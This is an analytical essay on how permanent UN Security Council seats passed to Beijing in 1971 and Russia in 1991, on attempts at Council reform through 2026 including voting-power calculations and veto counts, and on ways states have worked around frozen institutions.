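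The treaty's main function is to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the review conferences are probably a poor gauge of how well it does that. It worked tolerably well even when earlier conferences failed, and no new country has tested a weapon since 2006. Iran is a more serious test of the treaty than the failed conferences. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026, but the Council can act only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the measure, and one of the five had already bombed Iran's inspected sites. North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, has not suffered a comparable attack, and governments weighing the value of membership can compare the two cases.

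## Who inherits a permanent seat: China in 1971 and Russia in 1991

The UN Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council but has no rule for what happens when a civil war leaves two governments claiming the same seat, or when a permanent member breaks up. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the communist government in Beijing, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat without a vote. Nobody amended the Charter in either case, so Article 23 still lists the old names.

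### Two governments and one Chinese seat

China's communists proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October 1949, and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan. Each claimed to be the government of all China. The Nationalists kept China's UN seat, although they soon controlled little more than Taiwan.

Every year through the 1950s, the United States persuaded the General Assembly to postpone the question of who should hold China's seat. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls this an arbitrary tactic and says it became harder to sustain as newly independent Asian and African countries joined the UN. By 1960 the vote to postpone had narrowed to 42 to 34.

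In 1961 the United States tried another method. Under Article 18 of the Charter, the Assembly decides "important questions" by two thirds of the members voting, and it can add to the list of important questions by a simple majority. That year it added any proposal to change China's representation. In 1970 a proposal to seat Beijing received 51 votes to 49 and failed only because it needed two thirds. But the method was vulnerable, because a simple majority could also refuse to apply the two-thirds requirement.

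In July 1971 President Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing. His government now accepted that the People's Republic should have the Security Council seat, but it wanted the Nationalists to stay in the General Assembly as a second delegation. It also asked the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority for any proposal that would deprive the Nationalists of representation. Albania and 22 other countries proposed to seat Beijing and remove the Nationalists altogether. The Assembly voted on 25 October, and its verbatim record, *Restoration of the lawful rights of the People's Republic of China*, gives the results of the main votes.

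| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote first on the two-thirds rule (United States) | 61 | 53 | 15 |
| Require two thirds to remove the Nationalists (United States and others) | 55 | 59 | 15 |
| Vote separately on the words removing the Nationalists (United States) | 51 | 61 | 16 |
| Seat Beijing and remove the Nationalists (Albania and others) | 76 | 35 | 17 |

The United States lost the second vote. Six countries that had just supported it on the order of voting did not support it on the rule itself. Ireland voted against the rule, while Belgium, Italy, Morocco, the Netherlands and Tunisia abstained. If three of the 59 opponents had voted the other way, the rule would have survived. The Nationalist delegation said it would take no further part, and the Assembly adopted the Albanian text as Resolution 2758.

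The final vote would have just met the two-thirds requirement, which took 74 votes. But the American rule could still have changed the outcome if it had passed. Five countries that had voted for the rule, including Israel and Mexico, then voted for the resolution, and Tunisia said openly that it was switching because the rule had failed. Some of these governments would probably have voted differently if they could still have affected the result.

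### Why the veto did not apply

The Nationalists could have blocked two of the three legal routes to seating Beijing. They could have refused to ratify an amendment to Article 23, and either they or the United States could have vetoed the Security Council recommendations needed to expel one state and admit another.

The resolution's supporters argued that China was already a member and would remain one, so the Assembly only had to decide which of two delegations represented it. Albania called this a simple check of credentials, the documents that authorise a delegate to speak for a state. Senegal's delegate pointed out that the UN had 131 members and would still have 131 afterwards. The American plan to seat both governments, however, would in effect have added a member without the Security Council recommendation that the Charter requires.

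Opponents replied that this was in effect an expulsion. Madagascar's delegate noted that 59 states still recognised the Nationalist government, and Honduras argued that nobody could "restore" rights to a government that had never had them. The wording of the resolution helped their case, because in it the General Assembly decided to "expel forthwith the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek". Even Peru, which voted for the resolution, thought the word "expel" was imprecise.

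Albania and Senegal had the stronger argument, mainly because the Nationalists themselves claimed to sit in the UN as the government of all China. One delegate reminded the Assembly that the Nationalists' own representative had repeatedly stressed that China was "one and indivisible", which made it hard to defend seating two Chinese delegations. If the Nationalists had asked years earlier to sit as the government of Taiwan alone, they would have given up the permanent seat but might have kept a place in the Assembly.

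The Assembly could not formally decide who sat in the Security Council, which examines its own members' credentials. But in 1950 it had recommended that other UN bodies take account of its view when two governments claimed the same seat. The day after the Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, Secretary-General U Thant sent the text to the Council (Thant, 1971, *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*). Beijing's delegate took his seat there in November.

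### The Soviet seat changes hands

On 8 December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement declaring that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Meduza's *Spoiler* (2025) explains that the three republics had no authority to dissolve it on behalf of the others. On 21 December, eleven of the twelve remaining republics, all but Georgia, met in Alma-Ata (now Almaty), Kazakhstan, and confirmed the decision.

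The Alma-Ata texts, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994), fit together awkwardly. One declares that the Soviet Union "ceases to exist", but in another, signed the same day, the republics support "Russia's continuance" of Soviet membership in the UN, including the permanent seat. Ukraine signed both texts. In a third, Ukraine and Belarus promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan later did the same. This left Russia as the only heir to the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear-weapon state. A country that counted as new in 1991 could not have held that status because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date.

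Larry Johnson, then a UN lawyer, describes what followed in Just Security's *United Nations Response Options to Russia’s Aggression*. On 24 December the Soviet ambassador, Yuli Vorontsov, arrived at the UN Secretariat with a new flag and a letter from Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, stating that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership with the support of the other republics. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent the letter to every member state, and when none objected, his staff changed the nameplate. Vorontsov had been president of the Security Council that month as the Soviet delegate, and on 31 December he chaired a five-minute meeting as the Russian delegate. Nobody mentioned the change then or at the General Assembly's first full meeting afterwards, which Ukraine's delegate chaired.

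The silence was deliberate. One American official remarked, "The less said the better." Johnson recalls rumours that some members wanted a special session of the Assembly, which the permanent members strongly opposed in private. Another idea was to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but the Security Council would not have known whose votes to count while it waited. According to the American Bar Association's *How did the Soviet Union’s permanent seat end up in the hands*, Britain and France also worried about their own seats, because if a group of post-Soviet states could share a permanent seat, other countries might ask why the European Community needed two.

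### Continuing states and successor states

Yeltsin's letter used the word "continued" because lawyers distinguish a continuing state from a successor state. A country that loses territory is a continuing state if what remains is the same legal person as before, and it keeps its memberships and treaties however much it has shrunk. A successor state is a new legal person and has to apply to join the UN. The Assembly's legal committee set out the general rule in 1947, when Pakistan separated from India and applied for a new seat while India kept the existing one. Under that rule, a member keeps its membership when its constitution or borders change, and loses it only if the state itself becomes extinct.

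Russia had most of the features expected of a continuing state, including about three quarters of Soviet territory, about half the population, and the capital. Van de Riet (2023), in *No, Russia Can (Still) Not be Removed From the UN Security Council*, adds that Ukraine and Belarus had held their own UN seats since 1945 while Russia had none, which suggests that governments had always regarded the Soviet seat as Russia's. But under the 1947 rule, a state's membership ends when the state becomes extinct, and Russia had just signed two documents declaring the Soviet Union extinct. The other republics' agreement arguably resolved this problem, though the Charter does not provide for members to bequeath a seat.

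Yugoslavia broke up at about the same time, but its largest republic had no such agreement from the others. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Macedonia declared independence in 1991 and 1992. Serbia and Montenegro, with about 44 per cent of the population, formed a new federation and claimed to continue the old one. The other republics objected, and Serbia was backing one side in the war in Bosnia. In September 1992, nine months after Russia's own letter, the Security Council declared that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist, and Russia voted for the resolution. The Assembly then decided that Serbia and Montenegro could not automatically continue Yugoslavia's membership, told them to apply, and barred them from its work in the meantime.

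In one respect the government in Belgrade had a stronger case than Russia, because it had never agreed that its state was extinct. But the other republics disputed its claim and few governments wanted to help it, which mattered more. The UN handled the matter untidily. Its lawyers advised that the General Assembly had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership, so the old flag kept flying outside UN headquarters. Belgrade finally applied as a new member in 2000, after President Slobodan Milošević fell from power. When Montenegro left in 2006, Serbia kept that membership without dispute because the two had agreed on this in advance.

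But agreement among the successor states was not always enough. The Czech Republic and Slovakia tried to divide some of Czechoslovakia's positions in international organisations, and UN bodies refused. Van de Riet infers from this that only one state can continue a former member's membership. Both countries applied to the UN and joined on 19 January 1993.

### Ukraine's challenge to Russia's seat

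Ukraine has disputed Russia's right to the Soviet seat since February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. The *Statement of the MFA of Ukraine* (2022) argues that the status of the seat has been legally unsettled since 1991. The Charter requires a vote to admit a new member, and the UN never held one on Russia. Meduza's *Ukrainian Foreign Ministry calls for Russia to be excluded from UN* (2022) reports that the ministry contrasted this with the Czech and Slovak applications.

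Some lawyers propose a way to act on the argument. CEPA's *Expelling Russia from the UN Security Council* recommends a vote on the credentials of Russia's delegate and would give the seat to Ukraine. It relies on the precedents of China in 1971 and South Africa, whose credentials the General Assembly rejected in the 1970s because of apartheid. Supporters of the proposal also argue that Russia has broken the terms on which it took the seat. The Alma-Ata declaration committed its signatories to respect one another's borders, but the decision on the UN seat did not make this a condition.

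Johnson replies that the objection comes thirty years too late. Every government had a chance to object in 1991, and Ukraine had signed a document supporting Russia's claim. He also notes that independent Ukraine kept the Soviet republic's UN membership without a vote to admit it. Van de Riet sees a further problem with giving the seat to Ukraine. Ukraine was a separate UN member throughout the Soviet period, so it can hardly claim to be the continuation of the Soviet Union. He considers the South African precedent legally doubtful because it bypassed the Charter's procedure for suspending or expelling a member.

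Ukraine's position is also in some tension with its lawsuit against Russia under the Genocide Convention. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice treated Russia as a party to that convention because Russia continues the legal personality of the Soviet Union, which ratified it in 1954.

The political obstacles are at least as large. In March 2022, 141 members of the Assembly voted to condemn the invasion, but only 93 voted the next month to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. Removing Russia from the Security Council would be a much bigger step, and China has a strong reason to oppose the precedent because its own seat also rests on an interpretation of Article 23.

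The campaign has continued nonetheless. In October 2026, 24 Канал's *Найбільша афера століття* ("The greatest scam of the century") described a plan by Ukrainian diplomats to put the legality of Russia's membership before the Assembly, where Russia has no veto. In early December, experts were still urging the government to seek that debate, according to Укрінформ's *Україна має порушити в Генасамблеї ООН питання законності членства Росії*. A debate might embarrass Russia, but using it to change who holds the seat would be much harder, because Russia has no rival government for the Assembly to choose, as it did in 1971 when two governments claimed to be China's.

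### What Resolution 2758 decided about Taiwan

The dispute over China's seat concerns Taiwan's place in the UN, since hardly anyone now questions Beijing's right to the veto. China's government maintains that Resolution 2758 settled who represents all of China, including Taiwan, and that Taiwan therefore cannot take part in UN bodies separately. The UN Secretariat took a similar position in 2007, when it cited the resolution to turn away Taiwan's membership application.

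Taiwan's government and the United States read the resolution more narrowly. A bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 states that the resolution did not address the representation of Taiwan's people or take a position on Taiwan's sovereignty. The European Parliament and the British House of Commons passed similar motions in 2024. China's foreign ministry restated its own reading in a position paper in September 2025, and the two sides were no closer in 2026.

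The text favours the narrower reading, since it never mentions Taiwan. The UN General Assembly record also shows that governments voting for the resolution disagreed about the island. Algeria, one of its sponsors, called Taiwan an integral part of China. Senegal was not convinced that Beijing's authority should extend to Taiwan unless the island's people had a chance to decide for themselves, and Tunisia thought that giving Beijing the seat should not prejudge Taiwan's future. China's best answer is that both governments in 1971 regarded Taiwan as Chinese territory, so a decision about who represented China covered it without naming it. That explains the omission reasonably well, but the resolution still decided who would represent China, not who had sovereignty over Taiwan.

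The argument makes little practical difference to full UN membership, because China could veto Taiwan's admission. The wording matters more for lesser forms of participation, such as observing the World Health Organization's annual assembly, which Taiwan did from 2009 to 2016.

### How a permanent seat passes on

A permanent seat belongs to a state, and in practice has gone to whichever government other countries accept as ruling or continuing that state. The new holder does not have to resemble the old one. Beijing's government did not exist when the Charter was written, and the General Assembly had condemned it in 1951 for aggression in Korea. Russia had only about half the Soviet Union's population, and Yeltsin had done as much as anyone to dissolve the state whose seat he claimed.

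The Charter has no test for this acceptance, so it depended on politics. Beijing waited 22 years, largely because the United States organised the votes against it. Yeltsin's letter took effect within a week because the other permanent members wanted an orderly end to the Soviet Union and no discussion of their own seats. Neither China nor Russia has since tried to correct its name in Article 23. Inter Press Service (2022) asks whether they fear falling short of two thirds of the Assembly. They may well fear that, but they would also gain almost nothing from an amendment, and any other permanent member could block it by refusing to ratify.

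This flexibility has helped the permanent seats last, because the UN could adjust to a revolution and the collapse of a superpower without changing its rules. It also meant the founders could not control who would later hold the veto. Roosevelt had wanted a friendly China as a counterweight in Asia, but for its first two decades the People's Republic was one of the main countries the United States was trying to contain there.

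## Attempts to reform the Security Council, 1955–2026

UN members have enlarged the Security Council once, from eleven members to fifteen, through Charter amendments that the General Assembly adopted in 1963 and that took effect in 1965. All four new seats went to elected members. Governments have since proposed larger councils, new permanent seats and limits on the veto, but the Assembly has not voted on any of these plans as a Charter amendment.

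### The review conference that never met

In 1955, as Article 109 required, the General Assembly considered whether to call a conference to review the Charter, a decision no permanent member could veto. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc. But Commonwealth, west European, Scandinavian and neutral countries had doubts about the timing, since a conference during the Cold War might only have deepened the East–West split.

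The UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference to review the Charter "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee of all UN members to choose the time and place, according to its *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1957). The committee never chose a date, though the Assembly was still renewing its mandate in 1963. In 1955, the jurist Émile Giraud published an article on the value of studying a Charter revision that would "probably" not happen.

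### The enlargement of 1965

By December 1963 the UN had 113 members, up from 51 at its founding, and more than half were in Africa and Asia. These countries normally shared two of the Council's six elected seats under an informal agreement from 1946, which an American official said had been in dispute ever since. Several elections had ended in deadlock, and rival candidates had split the two-year term.

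The Soviet Union had opposed any Charter amendment since 1956, arguing that the government in Beijing, which it considered the real China, could not ratify it. The UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963) records the final debate. Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko said he had consulted Beijing and that it preferred to redistribute the existing seats. Albania, which usually spoke for Beijing at the UN, accused him of distorting the answer. Indonesia then quoted a Chinese letter calling enlargement and China's own seat "two matters of an entirely different nature". France wanted to wait for a text that everyone could accept. Ethiopia's delegate replied that African states had negotiated for more than six weeks and wanted a vote.

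The Assembly adopted the Council amendment by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. Only one permanent member voted for it, yet all five ratified it within 21 months.

| | Vote, 17 December 1963 | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| China (government in Taiwan) | For | August 1965 |
| France | Against | August 1965 |
| Soviet Union | Against | February 1965 |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | June 1965 |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August 1965 |

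The resolution called for ratifications by 1 September 1965, and the American one arrived the day before. In a message to the Senate, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), President Lyndon Johnson explained that the United States had abstained to keep its freedom of action while it studied the plan. It now supported the amendments partly because they did not change the veto or the permanent seats. A larger Council would also reduce the pressure to redistribute existing seats, some of which American allies held.

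Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, assured the senators that the United States would be no more likely to need its veto in the enlarged Council. Five members of the old Council could defeat a resolution without a veto by withholding their votes, and in the new one it would take seven, nearly the same proportion. Schwelb (1965), in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, thought this optimistic because it assumed that the United States, Britain and France would vote together. His doubt was reasonable, as the United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has since cast more than any other country.

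The French government and the foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly gave a different reason, arguing that a more representative Council would regain authority from the UN General Assembly, which they thought had become too important. Britain had complained in 1963 that governments could not be expected to ratify without knowing who would get the new seats. The resolution settled that by giving five of the ten elected seats to Africa and Asia, two to Latin America, two to western Europe and other states, and one to eastern Europe.

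The Soviet reversal is harder to explain. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate committee that his department had received no explanation. *The 1963/1965 Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations* (1966) cites a later Soviet note that called the Taiwan government's ratification illegal but did not dispute the amendments, and that referred to Beijing's statement that it would not object. The Soviet Union was competing with China for influence in Africa and Asia, and it had probably concluded that it could not keep blocking seats for African and Asian countries on China's behalf.

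The permanent members gave up very little in 1965, and refusing to ratify would have offended more than half of the UN's members. Their votes in the Assembly did not reliably predict what they would ratify.

### What the enlargement did to voting power

The Shapley–Shubik index is a standard measure of formal voting power. Suppose the members of a body vote yes one at a time, in a random order, until one member's vote makes the proposal pass. A member's score is the share of all possible orders in which it casts that decisive vote.

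In today's Council, a resolution needs nine votes including all five permanent members. An elected member is decisive only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three other elected ones. It comes ninth in one order out of 15. There are 3,003 ways to pick the eight members ahead of it from the other 14, and 84 of these include all five permanent members. Its score is therefore:

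1/15 × 84/3,003 = 0.0019

The ten elected members have a combined score of 0.0186, and the five permanent members share the remaining 0.9814 equally, at 0.1963 each. In the old Council, an elected member scored only when it came seventh out of eleven, after the five permanent members and one other elected member. Of the 210 possible groups of six preceding members, 5 met this condition, so its score was 1/11 × 5/210 = 0.0022.

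| | 11 members, 7 votes needed | 15 members, 9 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each permanent member | 0.1974 | 0.1963 |
| Each elected member | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |
| All elected members together | 0.0130 | 0.0186 |
| Permanent member's score divided by elected member's | 91 | 105 |

According to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, the elected members gained a little power as a group, but each one lost power because it had to share with more colleagues. The gap in power between a permanent member and an elected member widened.

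The size of this gap varies widely between indices. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, puts it at about 100 to 1 on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 to 1 on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 to 1 on the Deegan–Packel index. The Banzhaf index ignores the order of voting and counts the winning combinations that would lose if a given member left. The Council now has 848 winning combinations. Every one needs all the permanent members, while a given elected member is essential to 84, a ratio of 10.1 to 1. For the old Council the figures were 57 and 5, a ratio of 11.4 to 1. By this measure the gap narrowed in 1965, so the direction of the change also depends on the index.

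All these figures measure only formal power, because they are calculated as if every combination of votes were equally likely, without regard to alliances, aid or threats. The standard calculation also allows only yes and no votes, although in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. The voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover (2014) have tried to correct this flaw. Because of abstentions, the enlargement mattered in one way more than the index suggests. The six elected members could never reach the required seven votes by themselves, but the present ten can reach nine if no permanent member votes against. They did so in December 1973, when the Council endorsed a Middle East peace conference with no permanent member voting in favour.

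### The Razali plan and the rival plans of 2005

The end of the Cold War revived interest in new permanent seats, especially for Germany and Japan, which paid a large share of the UN's budget. In March 1997 the president of the General Assembly, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, proposed enlarging the Council to 24 members by adding five permanent seats without a veto and four elected seats. The new permanent seats would go to two industrialised states and one state each from Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

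Razali planned three stages. The Assembly would first approve the outline, then choose the countries, and then adopt a Charter amendment. The first two stages would need two thirds of the members voting, a lower threshold than the two thirds of all members that an amendment requires. A review conference would follow ten years after ratification.

Italy, which expected to be left out if Germany got a seat, had already organised opponents of new permanent seats into a group called the Coffee Club. They objected that Razali's method could commit the UN to a plan that fewer than two thirds of its members supported. *Three-phased approach towards charter amendment* reports that in November 1998 the Assembly decided that any Council reform would require two thirds of all members. This ruled out Razali's method, and his plan never came to a vote.

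Three groups submitted competing drafts in 2005, the UN's sixtieth year: the G4, Uniting for Consensus and the African Union. The G4 countries (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) supported one another's bids for permanent seats. Uniting for Consensus, formerly called the Coffee Club, wanted to add only elected seats. Its members included Italy, Pakistan, Mexico, Argentina and South Korea.

| | New permanent seats | Veto for new permanent members | New elected seats | Total members |
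|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | 6 | Not used for at least 15 years | 4 | 25 |
| African Union | 6 | Yes | 5 | 26 |
| Uniting for Consensus | 0 | None | 10, with re-election allowed | 25 |

The G4 and African plans differed only on the veto and one elected seat. The G4 needed 128 of the 191 votes and could not realistically get them without African support. The G4 foreign ministers negotiated a compromise with their African colleagues in July, but an African Union summit in August refused to drop the demand for a veto. China opposed a permanent seat for Japan. The United States supported one but opposed the G4 draft, which France co-sponsored. None of the three drafts came to a vote.

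### From the 2009 talks to the positions of 2026

The Assembly moved the subject into intergovernmental negotiations, which began in 2009. These cover the Council's size, its types of member, regional representation, the veto and working methods. They have continued in annual sessions without agreement on the main questions, and in October 2026 India was still asking for negotiations on an actual text.

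In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments called the veto a "key element" of Security Council reform. They promised to step up efforts to agree on the veto's future, including possible limits on its use, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The pact did not choose any of the rival reform plans.

African leaders repeated their demand at the General Assembly in September 2026. Nigeria asked for five elected African seats and at least two permanent ones, which would carry a veto for as long as the veto exists. *UNGA81* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by the Dominican Republic Post, notes that 18 of the 24 resolutions the Council adopted in 2025 under its enforcement powers concerned Africa, which has no permanent seat. But African governments have not agreed which of them would get the seats. *Security Council Reform is More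 Than Necessary* (Hitti, 2026) recounts that Secretary-General António Guterres called for reform in his last address to the Assembly, and that a BRICS summit in India had also done so that month.

On 26 October, India rejected permanent seats without a veto. *UNSC permanent seats without veto are second-class* (Singh 2026) reports that India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, told the negotiators that such seats would make their holders "second-class" members and leave the existing five permanent members in control. He argued that the 1965 enlargement had strengthened those five because it increased the number of elected members from six to ten without adding permanent ones. By the Shapley–Shubik index, the enlargement did increase each permanent member's power relative to each elected member's, but it slightly reduced the five's combined share. The Banzhaf index does not show the increase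 in relative power.

Parvathaneni's complaint about new seats is stronger. In a Council of 25 that needed 14 votes, as the G4 proposed in 2005, a permanent member without a veto would score 0.0012 on the Shapley–Shubik index, the same as an elected member of that Council and less than an elected member has today. But the index leaves out the value of never having to stand for election. India has served eight two-year terms since 1950 and must compete with Tajikistan in 2027 for its next. Germany lost an election for a seat to Austria and Portugal in June 2026, as CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* reports. Either country would gain a good deal from a permanent seat, even without a veto.

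### Which obstacle binds first

Three things make the Council hard to enlarge. Any permanent member can block an amendment by refusing to ratify it. Almost every candidate for a permanent seat has a regional rival that would rather have no new seat than see the candidate get it: Pakistan opposes India, Italy opposes Germany, South Korea opposes Japan, and Mexico and Argentina oppose Brazil. And an amendment needs the votes of 129 of the UN's 193 members, so 65 states can defeat it by voting against, abstaining or staying away.

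Rivalry among the other member states has been the first obstacle to new permanent seats. It matters so much because a plan needs a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. Uniting for Consensus is too small to block a plan alone, but Africa has 54 votes. If all the African states withheld their support, a plan could lose only ten of the other 139 votes and still pass. The permanent members' power over ratification gets most of the attention, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister, told Al Jazeera that the five do not want to give up their privilege. But they have not had to refuse an amendment since 1965, because no plan has got through the Assembly.

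The 1963 enlargement avoided this problem because elected seats rotate. Any African or Asian country could hope to hold one eventually, so none had a strong reason to block its neighbours. India's delegate credited the result to African and Asian solidarity. A permanent seat for India, by contrast, would put Pakistan at a lasting disadvantage to its rival. The closest modern equivalent to the 1963 plan is the Uniting for Consensus proposal, which the G4 and the African Union reject because it offers them no permanent seats.

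This order of obstacles is not quite certain, because governments can anticipate a refusal. Some may have put little effort into a compromise in 2005 because they expected China or the United States to block the result. Permanent members can also express sympathy for reform while leaving regional rivals to block it. If the rivals did agree, the 1965 precedent suggests that the five permanent members might accept more elected seats, and perhaps new permanent seats without a veto. But their own consent would be the first serious obstacle to limiting or abolishing the veto, since many other states would gladly vote for that change.

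### How often the five have used the veto

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals.

| | Total vetoes | On new UN members | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The Council on Foreign Relations lists more vetoes as of August 2026 (162 by Russia and 95 by the United States), partly because it includes later vetoes and probably partly because the two sources count differently.

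Veto use has followed the politics of the UN's membership. The Soviet Union cast most of the early vetoes, when the West had a majority in the General Assembly. The United States became the most frequent user after decolonisation, most often to protect Israel. Britain and France cast many of their vetoes over southern Africa. The 1990s had the fewest blocked drafts of any decade, with ten. Vetoes then became more common. Security Council Report counts 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. China joined it on ten, and every Chinese veto from 2007 to 2025 accompanied a Russian one.

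These totals understate the veto's influence. A permanent member can often stop a proposal by threatening to veto it, and governments drop or weaken many drafts before a vote.

### Whether a frozen Council is better than an abandoned one

Defenders of the veto argue that although it often keeps the Council from acting, great powers would ignore or leave a Council without it. Security Council Report calls the veto the condition on which the most powerful states joined the UN. It also describes the veto as a safety valve, because each permanent member can block Council action that might bring it into conflict with another permanent member. The Council could not enforce a vote to use force against Russia or the United States without risking a major war. Japan and Italy left the League of Nations after it had judged against them, but no permanent member has left the UN.

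The veto has done great harm to people in countries where a permanent member protects one side. Security Council Report blames vetoes and threats of vetoes for weak or meaningless responses to mass killing in Rwanda, Syria and elsewhere. No one has tested whether a permanent member would leave the UN if it lost a vote on, say, humanitarian aid. The argument that the veto keeps permanent members in the UN is most convincing for decisions to use force against one of the five or its close allies, and much less convincing for the many vetoes on smaller matters.

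The need to keep great powers in the UN is also an argument for the veto, but it does not require keeping the same permanent members as in 1945. No permanent member left when the Council grew in 1965. If great powers need a veto to participate, India has a reasonable claim to one, but it has stayed in the UN for eight decades without it. The five permanent members therefore have little reason to fear that India will leave if they deny it a permanent seat, which weakens its bargaining position.

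## Ways round the frozen bodies, 1950–2026

Governments that could not amend the founding texts of the postwar settlement have often got what they wanted by other means. Some have reinterpreted the text or taken a question to a different organ. Others have acted without authority, met in informal clubs or founded a parallel institution, a new body that does work formally assigned to an existing one. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly exempted India from its rules without changing the NPT.

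### When an abstention is not a veto

Read literally, the words "concurring votes" in Article 27 of the UN Charter meant that a permanent member's abstention would block a resolution, but the Security Council dropped that reading almost at once. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, disliked a resolution on Franco's Spain but did not want to stop it, so he abstained and the Council treated it as adopted. He said this should not be a precedent, but other permanent members soon abstained in the same way.

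In 1971, South Africa challenged the Security Council's practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. The Council had asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, which the Council had declared illegal. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained. The Court disagreed, finding that the Council's members, including the permanent ones, had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted this.

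The practice changed the effect of Article 27 without any state having to ratify an amendment. It was easy to adopt because the permanent five lost nothing by it, and each gained a way to let a resolution pass without endorsing it. At least one of them would have protested against a reading that narrowed the veto.

### Taking the question to the General Assembly

When the Soviet delegate returned to the Council in August 1950, he could again block action on Korea. The American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, proposed that the General Assembly act instead, and that November it adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. Under the resolution, if a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including armed force after an attack. A majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and so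 can any nine Council members (seven until 1965), because their vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed.

The Council first used the procedure over Suez. On 31 October 1956 it voted seven to two to call an emergency session, with Britain and France opposed. Within a week the Assembly had called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force to supervise it. The force entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's consent, and the last British and French troops left before Christmas. American pressure mattered more to Britain than the Assembly's votes, because the pound was falling and the United States would not support a rescue until the troops withdrew. An emergency session on Hungary met the same week as the one on Suez, and the Soviet Union ignored it.

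The United States designed the procedure when it could count on a majority in the Assembly. Decolonisation ended that majority, and an emergency session on Israel's actions in the occupied territories opened in 1997 and has resumed many times over American objections. The eleventh emergency session, on Ukraine, opened in February 2022 after Russia cast the only vote against calling it.

Two months later the Assembly adopted a proposal from Liechtenstein that requires it to meet within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto, to discuss that veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. The first debate followed a Russian and Chinese veto of new sanctions on North Korea. The rule exposes a permanent member to criticism but does not overturn the veto, and both Russia and the United States have cast more vetoes since.

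### Kosovo and the use of force without permission

In 1999 Russia was certain to veto any Security Council resolution authorising force against Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanian majority, so the NATO allies did not ask for one. They began bombing on 24 March and continued for 78 days. On 26 March the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian proposal to demand a halt. An independent commission later called the war "illegal but legitimate".

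*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) argues that the NATO bombing broke a rule and also challenged the Council's monopoly on legitimising force, setting a precedent for going round it. But the allies went back to the Council as soon as Yugoslavia gave way, because they wanted its authority for the occupation. In June the Council put Kosovo under UN administration and authorised a NATO-led force there, with China abstaining. Other states could use the precedent too, and President Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

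### Clubs without charters

Leaders can also avoid an institution's voting rules by meeting in informal groups that have none. *New Multilateralism* (2021) traces the Group of Seven (G7) to a 1975 summit of Western market democracies at Rambouillet, France, and regards the rapid spread of such groups as the new development. The larger Group of Twenty (G20), which includes China, India and Brazil, began as a meeting of finance ministers in 1999. Its leaders first met during the financial crisis of 2008.

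At their London summit in April 2009, the G20 leaders agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. The agreement showed how fast a club could move, but it had no legal force, and the IMF and national parliaments had to carry it out. The G20 also backed a shift of votes at the IMF and the World Bank. *Still in the woods* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2015) found that the reforms substantially failed to meet their stated objectives. Although the G20 could include China as an equal member, it could not redistribute votes in organisations where other members had a legal right to refuse.

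A club can drop a member as easily as it admits one, a risk that no permanent member of the Security Council faces. The G7 included Russia and was called the G8 until 2014, when the other seven members met without Russia after it annexed Crimea. In November 2025 President Donald Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 G20 summit in Miami.

### Why some institutions adjust faster than others

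In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy compares institutions to firms and argues that whether an old one adjusts depends largely on what its members could do or join instead. Many kinds of lender can finance a road or a dam, so a government dissatisfied with one development bank can credibly threaten to take its money to another. The IMF is much harder to replace. Lipscy explained in a Stanford News Service interview, *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, that a crisis lender needs ample money, access to sensitive information and a broad enough membership to give it political cover. Members therefore stay even if they think the Fund is unfair.

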